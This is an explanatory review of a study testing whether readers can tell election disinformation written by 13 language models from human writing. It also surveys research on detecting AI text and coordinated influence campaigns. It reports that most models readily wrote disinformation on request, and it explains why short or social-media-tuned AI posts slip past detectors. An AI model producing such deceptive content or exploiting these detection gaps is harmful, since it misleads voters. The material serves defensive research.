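# How well people can tell AI-written election disinformation from human writing: the study by Angus R. Williams and colleagues

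## What the study tested and how

When 2,340 people in the UK judged short pieces of election disinformation in 2024, they took the output of nine out of 13 large language models for human writing more than half the time. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, passed as human more often than the human writers did. (A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes text in answer to a prompt. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive.)

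Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues reported the result in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, which they posted as a preprint in August 2024 and PLOS ONE published on 17 March 2025. The paper has ten authors, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Angus R. Williams, the corresponding author, is a data scientist on the institute's online safety team and wrote a dissertation on misinformation and AI at the University of Bristol.

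### What an influence operation needs

An influence operation is a coordinated, covert campaign to spread false or misleading narratives. Both states and private groups run them. They need text believable enough that readers don't suspect a single organiser, and enough of it to make a claim appear to have widespread, spontaneous support. In the best-known example, during the 2016 US election, about 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency, often called a troll farm, published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at their busiest, across 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to Williams and colleagues. Researchers still disagree about what effect the operation had.

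Foreign operators have tended to struggle with local detail. A writer abroad has to know the places, grievances and way of speaking of the people they are imitating, and a mistake in any of these can expose the account as fake.

One way around the problem was to copy other people's writing. François, Nimmo and Eib (2019), in *The IRACopyPasta Campaign*, described 50 Instagram accounts that Facebook removed in October 2019 and traced to Russia. The operators posed as Black activists, Confederates, gun owners and Bernie Sanders supporters, among others, and mostly reposted what real Americans had written, including screenshots of tweets, memes and passages from Wikipedia. François and colleagues thought the operators probably did this to blend in with their audience and to avoid mistakes by writing less English themselves. They still made some mistakes, such as "What the future for their children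 will be?"

Copying had drawbacks too. Accounts in the same group kept posting the same material within hours or days of one another, which made them look like a network. They also had little personality and attracted little attention. A post copied from Sanders's account got 105 likes, compared with more than 65,000 for the original.

A slightly more elaborate method, spintax, uses software to make small rule-based changes to a message, so that no two accounts post exactly the same words. Williams and colleagues think both methods are easy to spot once a reader sees several of the messages together. An LLM could avoid that weakness by writing each message afresh, in the voice of a chosen political character and with local references. The researchers estimate that this would cost a tiny fraction of what hired writers do. Nobody had tested across a wide range of models whether readers would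 notice that the messages were AI-written.

### Earlier experiments with readers

Researchers had already tested single models. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and concluded that people were largely unable to tell its news stories from human ones. But they asked readers a slightly different question, which was how credible each story seemed. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times report on the seizure of a North Korean ship and had it write the rest. Readers found the smallest version's articles much less credible than the original, while articles from the two larger versions were as credible as the original and in one case more so. In a second experiment, none of the news stories about immigration changed readers' attitudes to it.

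In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed 4,600 people profiles like those on job, dating and home-rental sites and asked which ones they thought an AI had generated. Over the three main experiments, of six in total, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much. Participants shared the same unreliable rules of thumb. For instance, they took family topics and the first person as signs of a human author, though neither was a reliable sign.

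That made the guesses predictable. Jakesch and colleagues trained software on them and used it to select AI-generated profiles that people were likely to think were human. New participants judged these profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for real people's profiles and 51.6% for ordinary AI-generated profiles. The phrase "more human than human" comes from this result and applies only to the selected profiles.

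The closest earlier study on this subject is *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, by Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023). Its 697 respondents judged tweets from a pool of 220 on topics such as vaccines, 5G and climate change. Some were written by real Twitter users and some by GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Half the tweets were true and half false. Respondents identified the author correctly about 50% of the time. They recognised 63% of the human tweets as human but only 37% of the GPT-3 tweets as AI, so they answered "human" for 63% of the tweets of both kinds. They could not tell the two apart and leaned towards answering "human", which matters a good deal when interpreting the scores in the later study.

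*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* later reported similar results for live conversation. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, interrogators judged it to be human significantly more often than they judged real people to be human.

### The models, and whether they comply

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the models would write election disinformation at all. They built a set of 2,200 requests called DisElect, half about voting (false dates, false rules on voter ID) and half about 50 named Members of Parliament (MPs), and added 50 harmless election questions for comparison. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the answers into refusals, soft refusals (a neutral or opposing text in place of the one requested), incoherent text and compliance. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of requests in any category, even though the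 researchers used no tricks to get round refusals. All three refused more often when the request called for a right-wing voice. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of the harmless questions.

The same 13 models then supplied the texts for the test with human readers.

| Model | Developer | First announced | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 2.85 |
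| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | 2.7 |
| Flan-T5 | Google | October 2022 | 2.85 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | OpenAI | November 2022 | undisclosed |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | March 2023 | undisclosed |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | undisclosed |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 13 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | September 2023 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | December 2023 | undisclosed |
| Phi-2 | Microsoft | December 2023 | 2.7 |
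| Gemma | Google | February 2024 | 7 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 70 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and how many it has is a rough measure of its size. The last five models in the table with a stated size, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, ran in a compressed form that needs less memory but can lose some accuracy on complex tasks. The researchers chose this form because someone running a covert operation may well prefer a model on their own machine to a company's service that monitors its users. They left out Anthropic's Claude and Baidu's Ernie. By late 2026, all 13 models tested are several generations old.

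### The texts

The researchers divided a disinformation operation into four stages and tested a different kind of text at each. First, a news article makes the false claim. Fake social media accounts, represented in the test by their biographies, are then set up to spread it. Posts from these accounts react to the news, and replies to posts add to the impression that people care about it. The test used only the first two sentences of each news article, so all the texts were short, and none required keeping up a style or a consistent set of invented facts over a full page.

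There were three experiments:

- **Experiment 1a** concerned an MP accused of misusing campaign funds. The account biography, the post and the reply had to come from a left-wing persona, meaning the political identity that the writer was told to adopt.
- **Experiment 1b** used the same accusation with a right-wing persona.
- **Experiment 2** concerned a false claim that the voting date in Vauxhall, a district of London, had moved to 26 July. The persona was a right-wing resident.

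For the first two experiments, the researchers picked the MP whom the models had least often refused to write about. They have not disclosed the MP's name, and in everything the participants read, they replaced the name and any mention of a party or constituency with placeholders. Experiment 2, the test of local knowledge, has no left-wing counterpart. It differed from experiment 1b in its subject, setting and participants, so a gap between their scores could have several explanations.

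The researchers used one simple prompt per stage in each experiment. The prompt for a news article gave the claim but no persona, and the one for an account biography gave a persona and a place of residence but not the claim. The prompts for posts and replies included both the claim and a persona, and the reply prompt also supplied a post to agree with. The researchers did not reword any prompts to make the results sound more human, so someone who took the time to refine them could probably have got better text from the same models.

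Every source produced 15 texts per stage. Most models wrote all 15 in a single list of variations. GPT-2, T5, GPT-Neo and Flan-T5 could not follow that instruction, so the researchers ran each prompt 15 times. This slightly complicates comparisons between old and new models, because a model writing a list has its earlier items in context and can avoid repeating them.

The human texts came from another research team, whose members knew the subject reasonably well and had no part in generating the AI texts. They wrote to the same prompts as the AI, which made the comparison fair in one sense. But they were researchers pretending to be, for example, an angry right-wing voter in Vauxhall, whereas Spitale and colleagues had used tweets that people really posted. Outperforming these texts is therefore not the same as outperforming an actual angry voter or a professional propagandist.

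### The readers

Williams and colleagues recruited 780 adults for each experiment between 2 March and 7 June 2024, replacing anyone who failed the attention checks. They balanced left-wing and right-wing participants in experiments 1a and 1b. For experiment 2, they recruited only Londoners, who lean left, and participants did not necessarily know Vauxhall. The participants were well educated, with about 60% holding a degree in experiments 1a and 1b and about 75% in experiment 2. Only 3% of participants in experiment 2 were 65 or older.

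Participants in the MP experiments learned from an information sheet that they would read misinformation about an anonymous politician, that AI sometimes generates social media content, and that some of them might see AI text mixed in with human text. The sheet did not give the proportion of AI text, which was half for every participant. The software randomly assigned each person to a single model. At each stage, it showed them 15 of that model's texts and 15 human ones in random order, plus one attention check, with the prompt displayed alongside. Participants labelled each text "human" or "AI".

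Each person made 30 judgements per stage and 120 in all, 60 of them on AI text. With 780 participants divided among 13 models, about 60 people judged each model's writing in each experiment, making some 3,600 judgements per model. Those judgements cover only 60 texts, 15 for each stage. Each experiment also used 60 human-written texts, which all 780 participants read. This is enough data to measure quite precisely how people reacted to these particular texts, but it gives weaker support for claims about everything a model or a person might write.

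The random assignment was imperfect because the 13 groups were not all drawn from one pool at one time. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, almost seven weeks after recruitment began, so in at least one experiment the people who judged Llama 3 must have joined later than some of the others. A difference of a few weeks probably had little effect on the scores.

The set-up was in some ways easier for readers than real life. They knew that AI text might be present, they had nothing to do but look for it, and they saw 15 attempts by the same model at the same task, so they could notice repeated phrases. But they had only the text to judge by, while a social media user can also look at an account's age, followers and other posts.

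Outsiders can check part of the analysis using the code and data behind the Alan Turing Institute's *LLM Election Disinfo Paper*, which include the DisElect prompts and the counts of "human" answers in each experiment. The researchers withheld participants' demographic details for privacy, so nobody else can rerun the analysis of how people's answers relate to their age, education or politics.

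## What participants answered and what the scores mean

Williams and colleagues scored each model on what they called its humanness:

humanness = "human" answers about AI-written texts ÷ all answers about AI-written texts

If 60 people read a text and 36 of them call it human, its humanness is 60%.

### The scores

Nine models averaged more than 50%. Llama 3 scored highest at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%, and only these two outscored the human writers. GPT-2 and T5, the two oldest models, scored lowest. In one example from the study, GPT-2 was prompted for a tweet complaining about the voting date in Vauxhall but wrote about an election in Pennsylvania.

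Scores also varied a lot between texts by the same model. Readers gave 19% of Llama 3's texts and 17% of Gemini's a humanness of 75% or more, but at least 12% of each model's texts scored below 50%. This spread shows that some texts are more convincing than others, so an operator who picked out the best ones could do better than these averages. The researchers took the spread to mean that some readers are much better at the task than others, but that doesn't follow, because each text's score is already an average over everyone who read it.

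Average humanness across the models was 53% in experiment 1a (the MP accusation, left-wing persona), 48% in 1b (the same accusation, right-wing persona) and 44% in experiment 2 (the Vauxhall voting date).

Refusals account for some of the differences in scores. Llama 2 and Gemma sometimes refused to write what the prompt asked for, and readers easily recognised a refusal as AI. Neither model refused anything in experiment 1a, where Gemma came second and Llama 2 third, ahead of Gemini. Llama 2 did far worse with a right-wing persona. An operator could delete the refusals, so both models' overall scores understate how convincing the rest of their writing was. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model that often refuses is not much use for producing text in bulk.

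The researchers also used a statistical method called regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds of a "human" answer when the other factors stay the same. Odds are the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. The table shows each model's odds as a multiple of GPT-2's.

| Model | Experiment 1a | Experiment 1b | Experiment 2 | All |
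|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.29 | 1.26 | 2.42 | 1.58 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.53 | 1.53 | 3.15 | 2.11 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 2.80 | 2.72 | 3.18 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.51 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4 | 2.51 | 1.91 | 2.61 | 2.22 |
| Llama 2 | 3.22 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.32 |
| Mistral | 2.60 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3.31 | 3.76 | 3.46 | 3.19 |
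| Phi-2 | 2.71 | 2.77 | 2.32 | 2.49 |
| Gemma | 3.14 | 1.52 | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3 | 3.97 | 3.05 | 4.00 | 3.49 |

Newer models generally did better. The correlation between a model's age and its humanness was −0.82, where −1 would mean humanness fell in a perfectly straight line with age. Much of this correlation comes from the three oldest models. Among the ten released from October 2022 onwards, the trend is much weaker, and the older version of GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4. Size was also a poor guide to humanness. Flan-T5 and Phi-2, each with fewer than 3 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-4. Flan-T5's sample tweet about Vauxhall resembles how many people write online. It is a single sentence, all in lower case, about not knowing why the date has changed.

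### Which texts passed, and with whom

Texts were more likely to pass if they differed from the model's other attempts at the same task. The researchers measured this difference with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a word a high score if it appears often in one text and in few others. Comparing the word scores of two texts gives a similarity between 0, for no words in common, and 1, for the same words in the same proportions. A text's TF-IDF distance is 1 minus its average similarity to the model's other texts for that prompt.

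Over all three experiments, an increase of one standard deviation in this distance raised the odds of a "human" answer by 26%. That would take a text from a 50% chance of a "human" answer to about 56%. The effect was about as large in experiments 1b and 2 but absent in 1a. In the paper's text, 1b is the exception, but the results table shows it was 1a. Experiment 1a was also the only one without refusals. Refusals tend to sound alike, so part of the apparent benefit of variety may come from readers recognising them.

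Readers' characteristics made little difference. Gender and education had no detectable effect. Older readers were slightly more likely to call AI text human in experiment 1a. People further to the right were also slightly more likely to do so in the two experiments with a right-wing persona, where each standard deviation further right raised the odds by 8% and 12%. Because the regression used only the answers about AI texts, it can't show whether right-leaning readers were worse at spotting AI or more willing to accept right-wing text as human, whoever wrote it.

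More recent evidence also suggests that demographics matter little. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, had 786 people work on tasks in online groups of three, some of which secretly included AI agents. They found no link between participants' age, gender, education or knowledge of AI and how well they identified their teammates as human or AI. However, each person judged only two teammates, too few to measure individual skill reliably.

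The results on the four kinds of text are harder to interpret. By raw score, social media text was the easiest to fake, with 11 of the 13 models doing best on either posts or replies. In the regression, news text had the best odds of passing in experiments 1b and 2, 39% and 35% higher than account biographies, but the worst odds in 1a, 15% lower than biographies. The news prompt was the same in 1a and 1b, so the persona can't explain the change. Refusals probably explain some of it, since Llama 2 and Gemma never refused to write news but did refuse other requests in 1b, which made news look better by comparison. The regression also adjusts for how similar the texts are, which may raise the odds for news text because short reports of a single accusation are bound to resemble one another.

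### Why 50% is the wrong threshold

A model's humanness score counts only what readers said about that model's texts, not what they said about the human texts. A reader who answered "human" every time would give every model a score of 100% without distinguishing anything. A score above 50% therefore doesn't show that readers can't tell a model from a person, though the paper's abstract suggests it does by saying that almost all the models released since 2022 wrote text "indiscernible by human evaluators over 50% of the time".

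Signal detection theory deals with this by separating how well people can tell two things apart from their general leaning towards one answer, known as response bias. The measure of how well they can tell them apart is called discriminability, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* explains the calculation for judgements about sentences. Applied to human and AI texts, it becomes:

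d′ = z(share of human texts called human) − z(share of AI texts called human)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means readers can't tell the texts apart. If readers don't favor either answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers.

The following figures are invented to show how humanness can mislead.

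| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts called human (humanness) | 55% | 45% |
| Human texts called human | 75% | 45% |
| Correct answers overall | 60% | 50% |
| d′ | 0.55 | 0 |
| Share of humanness | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Model A has the higher humanness, above 50%, but its texts are easier to detect. Its readers correctly identify 75% of the human texts and 45% of the AI texts, which gives an overall accuracy of 60% and a d′ of 0.674 − 0.126, or about 0.55. Model B's readers are only guessing, and its humanness is below 50% because they answer "AI" slightly more often than "human".

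In the real results, seven of the nine models that scored above 50% still scored no higher on average than the human texts beside them, so readers of those seven must have answered "human" more than half the time overall. Some of the gaps between the model and human scores may be too small to matter, but a score above 50% does not by itself show that readers couldn't tell the difference. Comparing humanness between studies is also risky. GPT-3's tweets scored 63% in the experiment by Spitale and colleagues, slightly more than Llama 3 here, because readers in that experiment leaned towards answering "human" for everything.

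Williams and colleagues partly addressed the problem with a second measure:

share of humanness = AI texts called human ÷ all texts called human

For the invented models, this is 55 ÷ (55 + 75) = 0.42 for A and 45 ÷ (45 + 45) = 0.50 for B, which puts them in the right order. A score of 0.50 means the model and the human writers did equally well, since each reader saw equal numbers of AI and human texts. In experiment 1a, using this measure instead of humanness would reverse the order of the models in second, third and fourth place, putting Gemini ahead of Llama 2 and Gemma.

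The share is not a full substitute for d′. If readers call 90% of human texts and 75% of AI texts human, the share is 0.45 and d′ is 0.61. If more suspicious readers call only 30% and 20% human, the share falls to 0.40 and d′ falls to 0.32. The lower share makes the AI text look easier to spot, but the lower d′ shows that it is harder. The paper gives no d′ for any model, though the answer counts released by the Alan Turing Institute should be enough to calculate it.

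### When a model outscores the human writers

When a model outscores the human writers, d′ is negative and readers are wrong more often than right. If readers couldn't tell the texts apart, they would call both kinds human equally often, apart from chance variation. So when AI text consistently scores higher, readers must be noticing a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

Jakesch and colleagues had already found that readers relied on misleading cues in online profiles, and newer studies have found the same with other kinds of text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Among readers who received no feedback, those who felt most confident made the most mistakes. Many assumed that the more readable passage was the human one. According to the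 published version, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, these readers' odds of being right were almost eight times higher when they found the human passage easier to read.

In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, participants could judge each teammate to be human or AI, or answer "not sure". They called AI teammates human in 52% of their judgements and human teammates human in 56%. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was 0.117, not reliably different from zero. People suspected teammates of being AI if they replied quickly or seemed to follow a script, but these impressions had little to do with who was an AI. The conversations did contain enough clues for software to classify the teammates accurately.

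Llama 3 and Gemini outscored the human writers in both MP experiments. Eight of the 13 models outscored them on at least one kind of text in those experiments, most often news. Williams and colleagues suggest that news may be easier to fake because it has a fixed, polished style.

How impressive this is depends on the human writers, whose imitations of partisans may have read as artificial. What writers know about the test can also affect how human they sound. In *Can Humans Detect AI? (2026)*, a study of AI-assisted writing, judges compared texts by writers who had been warned about AI detection with texts by writers who had not. They picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. Even a modest effect like this could matter, because a model's lead over human writers may also be modest.

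Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) found a result similar to the one for Llama 3 and Gemini, using a more natural comparison. Their paper, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, compared AI imitations with real contributions to *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme. The imitations were rated above the originals, which makes it less likely that AI can only outdo people who are pretending to be someone else. But judging how authentic a statement seems differs from judging whether a person wrote it, and remarks made aloud in a debate may compare badly with prepared text.

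### How the test affected the answers

The more often readers took a model's texts for human, the less often they recognised the accompanying human texts as human, with a correlation of −0.92 across the models. Everyone in an experiment read the same human texts, so the quality of those texts can't explain this pattern. Williams and colleagues suggest it may be a sign that AI content could undermine trust in what people write in good faith.

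Another, simpler explanation they offer is that participants probably expected about half the texts to be AI-written, although nobody had told them so. If a reader expects 15 human texts out of 30, each AI text they mistake for human writing leaves one fewer "human" answer for the texts people wrote. The two scores would then move in opposite directions even if nobody's trust in human writing had changed.

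An experiment with voices supports this explanation. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played people in the UK the same 40 human recordings alongside different AI voices. Listeners called the human recordings human 81% of the time when the AI voices were generic, 62% when they were convincing clones of real speakers, and 72% in a third test that included both kinds of AI voice. Yet across all the voices, human and AI, about 60% of answers were "human" in every test. Listeners seem to have had a rough idea of how many voices to call human, and to have picked the ones that sounded most human.

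If readers of the election texts did the same, we can infer little from the −0.92 about trust outside the experiment. People scrolling through social media don't know how many of the posts are AI-written, and they may believe a post even if they think an AI wrote it. A test of trust would have to measure whether exposure to AI text makes people doubt genuine posts they see later.

The voice experiment supports the decision to show each reader only one model. The clones' own score rose from 58% to 70% when the experiment also included the less convincing generic voices. If Williams and colleagues had mixed their models, GPT-2's mistakes might have made Llama 3's writing look more human than it did beside human writing alone.

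Williams and colleagues acknowledge that repeated phrases could help participants recognize a model's writing. The warning about AI text probably also lowered humanness by making participants more suspicious. They would be more suspicious of human texts too, so a warning could lower the humanness scores of both kinds of text while leaving d′ much the same. Williams and colleagues suggest running the test without mentioning AI. Yan and colleagues did not tell participants about the AI agents before they worked together, and those participants performed close to chance.

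### The local test

The abstract also says that the models can produce high-quality disinformation "even in hyperlocalised scenarios". The evidence comes from experiment 2, on the Vauxhall voting date, where the models did worst. Ten of the 13 had their lowest score there, including Llama 3 and Gemini, neither of which outscored the human writers. The human texts had their highest score of the three experiments. Only two models outscored the human writers on any kind of text in this experiment, compared with eight in the MP experiments.

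The experiment can't show that local knowledge gave the models away, because the topic and the readers changed along with the setting. The placeholders in the MP experiments also removed some of the specific detail that might have helped a human writer stand out. In experiment 2, the human writers could use such detail freely, and one sample tweet has a hashtag for Vauxhall Conservatives and a jibe about "labour liars". To isolate the effect of locality, researchers would need to show similar readers local and national versions of the same false claim.

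## Whether readers or software can catch AI-run influence operations

The people who judged the election texts were members of the public, chosen without regard to how much AI writing they had seen. People who work with AI writing can do far better, at least on longer texts.

### Readers

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine native English speakers through a freelancing site and gave each 60 articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

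Four of the nine readers either didn't use LLMs or used them only for things other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged 51.7% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The other five often used LLMs for writing and editing. They caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the human ones. (The paper's text gives these false-alarm rates as 52.5% and 3.3%, a difference of one judgement each.) These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.1 for the inexperienced readers and 3.2 for the frequent users. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

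The frequent users then judged another 240 articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro and some that the researchers had disguised to escape detection. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong about only one.

The researchers tested only nine people and did not pick the frequent users at random. One of the first five people they tested edited AI text every day and got almost everything right, so they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The near-perfect record also came from the group's vote, and individual readers could do much worse. One frequent user caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones, because they relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

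The frequent users knew which words AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but people make more mistakes. This is some reason to think teaching people about AI writing would help them recognize it.

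But readers need a whole article to spot several of these clues. A two-sentence news opening, for example, has no conclusion, so readers can't check whether the conclusion is vague. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts. The telltale words also differ between models. One frequent user who relied heavily on vocabulary did worse when the AI articles came from Claude, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written ones in that round.

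Results for tweets are much closer to chance. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, recruited 250 people online to judge tweets on subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. Accuracy was 61.2% when the AI tweets came from the standard version of GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from a version adapted to social media. The standard version's tweets were usually longer than people's and had far more emojis, while the adapted version's hardly differed from people's in length or emoji use.

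Knowing who is supposed to be speaking may not help much either. Herbold and colleagues named the speaker in an experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*. In it, 948 British adults read real *Question Time* answers by 112 public figures and imitations by GPT-4 Turbo, without knowing that AI had written any of them. They rated the imitations as more authentic, even with the real answer alongside.

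Yet participants thought the real and imitated answers conveyed different messages about half the time. The researchers examined some of these mismatches and found that in about 26% of them, GPT-4 Turbo had given the speaker an entirely different position from their real one. The imitations may have seemed better partly because they answered the question, which politicians often avoid doing.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, also conclude that people can't recognise AI-written news, but their evidence is weak. About 98% of their texts were AI-written, so if the 2,318 judgements were spread evenly, fewer than 50 concerned human writing. The reported figures are also inconsistent. With 1,054 participants, the average would be 2.2 judgements each, but the paper reports that everyone judged at least five texts and that the median was 12.

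### Detectors

A detector is software that labels a text as human-written or AI-written. Some companies train dedicated detectors, but people can also use a general-purpose model as one by asking it whether a human or an AI wrote a text.

Commercial detectors and general-purpose language models are now both very accurate on long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used 36,427 documents to compare several general-purpose models with Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Staff from Pangram and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test of either product. General-purpose models have improved quickly. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o,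 from 2024, judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%.

However, the documents averaged 751 words and were mostly in genres such as essays, peer reviews, news and fiction. Language also affects detection. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period but caught just 71% of AI text in languages other than English.

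Short texts are harder for a mathematical reason, which Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set out. Many detectors score each token (a word or part of a word) by how predictable it is, and then average the scores. An average over a few tokens is unreliable, just as ten tosses are a poor guide to whether a coin is fair. To catch a share p of AI texts while wrongly flagging a share α of human ones, a detector needs a text of at least n tokens:

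n = (1/ρ) × [(z(1 − α) × σ_human + z(p) × σ_AI) ÷ (μ_AI − μ_human)]²

Here μ is the average token score for each kind of text, σ is the standard deviation of the token scores, and z is the same conversion as in the formula for d′. ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for the relationship between neighbouring tokens. Because the gap between human and AI scores is squared, halving it quadruples the required length. In the researchers' simulation, the gap was a quarter of a standard deviation, and catching 80% of AI texts with 1% false positives took 298 tokens, or somewhat over 200 words.

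Janga and Zhan then tested three freely available detectors on encyclopedia text, news and product reviews. The table gives the results for the best of them, Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. The middle column uses a separate threshold for each text length, set to flag about 5% of human texts.

| Length in tokens | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged with a threshold set on 200-token texts |
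|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 29% |
| 50 | 22% | 17% |
| 100 | 29% | 19% |
| 200 | 59% | 7% |

The last column shows the danger of setting up a detector on articles and then using it on posts. Even with the right threshold, most of the posts it flagged on a social network could be false positives. Suppose people wrote 990,000 posts of about 50 tokens and a covert campaign used AI to write another 10,000. At the rates in the middle column, Binoculars would flag about 2,200 of the campaign's posts and 49,500 of the human ones, so roughly 96% of the flagged posts would be written by people.

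Janga and Zhan did not test commercial detectors, which may do better. But *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical writing, found Pangram 4 "especially weak on short passages". Dawkins and colleagues found that the commercial detector GPTZero was about 95% accurate on tweets from the standard GPT-4o but no better than chance on tweets from the adapted versions. Even a detector they trained on output from the most convincing adapted version reached only 72% accuracy, and a defender would rarely have that output to train on.

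In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) proposed training detectors on more realistic examples and judging accounts instead of posts. They had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in real discussions, producing messages that averaged 136 characters. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70. Their best new detectors scored 0.96 to 0.97 on the same kind of data, but only about 0.72 on posts from an older collection of real AI-run Twitter accounts.

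When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, the AUC on those real accounts rose to between 0.94 and 0.99. Twenty posts per account were enough for about 0.97. This is the most encouraging result for detectors on social media, but they warn that the accounts were fairly easy to spot, having been collected only because they had openly revealed themselves as bots. The method also has few scores to average when an account has posted only a few times.

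### AI text from honest writers

Even a perfect detector would show only whether a person or an AI wrote a text. AI-written text was a useful sign that something was wrong with an account when few people wrote with AI, but it is a much weaker sign now.

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected material from American candidates who ran for office between 2023 and 2025. Pangram 3 labelled 8.2% of 15,714 posts on X and 7.5% of the text samples from campaign websites as wholly or partly AI-written. The X figure covers only posts of at least 70 tokens, the minimum Pangram 3 needed. The researchers found only one disclosure of AI use on the websites. The candidates were campaigning under their own names, so their posts were not a covert operation.

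Newspapers also use AI, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). The study also shows how much the choice of detector can matter. Pangram and GPTZero disagreed about 118 of 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram labeled the article AI and GPTZero labeled it human.

Some people may also be falsely accused more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that online posts by people who were probably autistic had 25% higher odds of being labeled AI-generated. Dawkins and colleagues add that AI helps people write in languages they don't know well, and they treat AI authorship as only one piece of evidence in most investigations. A platform that removed every AI-written post would silence many honest users and still miss propaganda that people wrote or copied.

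### Signals across accounts

An influence operation is distinguished by accounts that secretly work together. Researchers therefore look for coordination signals, such as accounts whose posts share timing, links or meaning.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested several of these signals on 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, during the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They added AI-written campaigns to the data, each with 5 to 20 fake channels that published ordinary posts and occasionally pushed a fictional claim. Since they knew which channels were fake, they could measure how many each method found.

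Searching for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only on campaigns that had that feature. Comparing the meaning of posts worked on many more. Software converts each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. It then counts how often two channels publish close matches within six hours of each other, adjusts for how much they post, and gives the highest scores to channels with the strongest ties. This method picked out every campaign whose channels pushed the claim four times a day, including those that mixed English and Russian.

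Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel pushed a vague claim once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one fake at most. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the fakes in the hardest campaign also flagged 17% of the genuine channels. False alarms varied widely by political group, affecting 30% of the channels on alternative geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. Some of the groups were small, so these percentages are rough. Channels that relay the same news sources resemble one another, so the software can wrongly flag them as a campaign.

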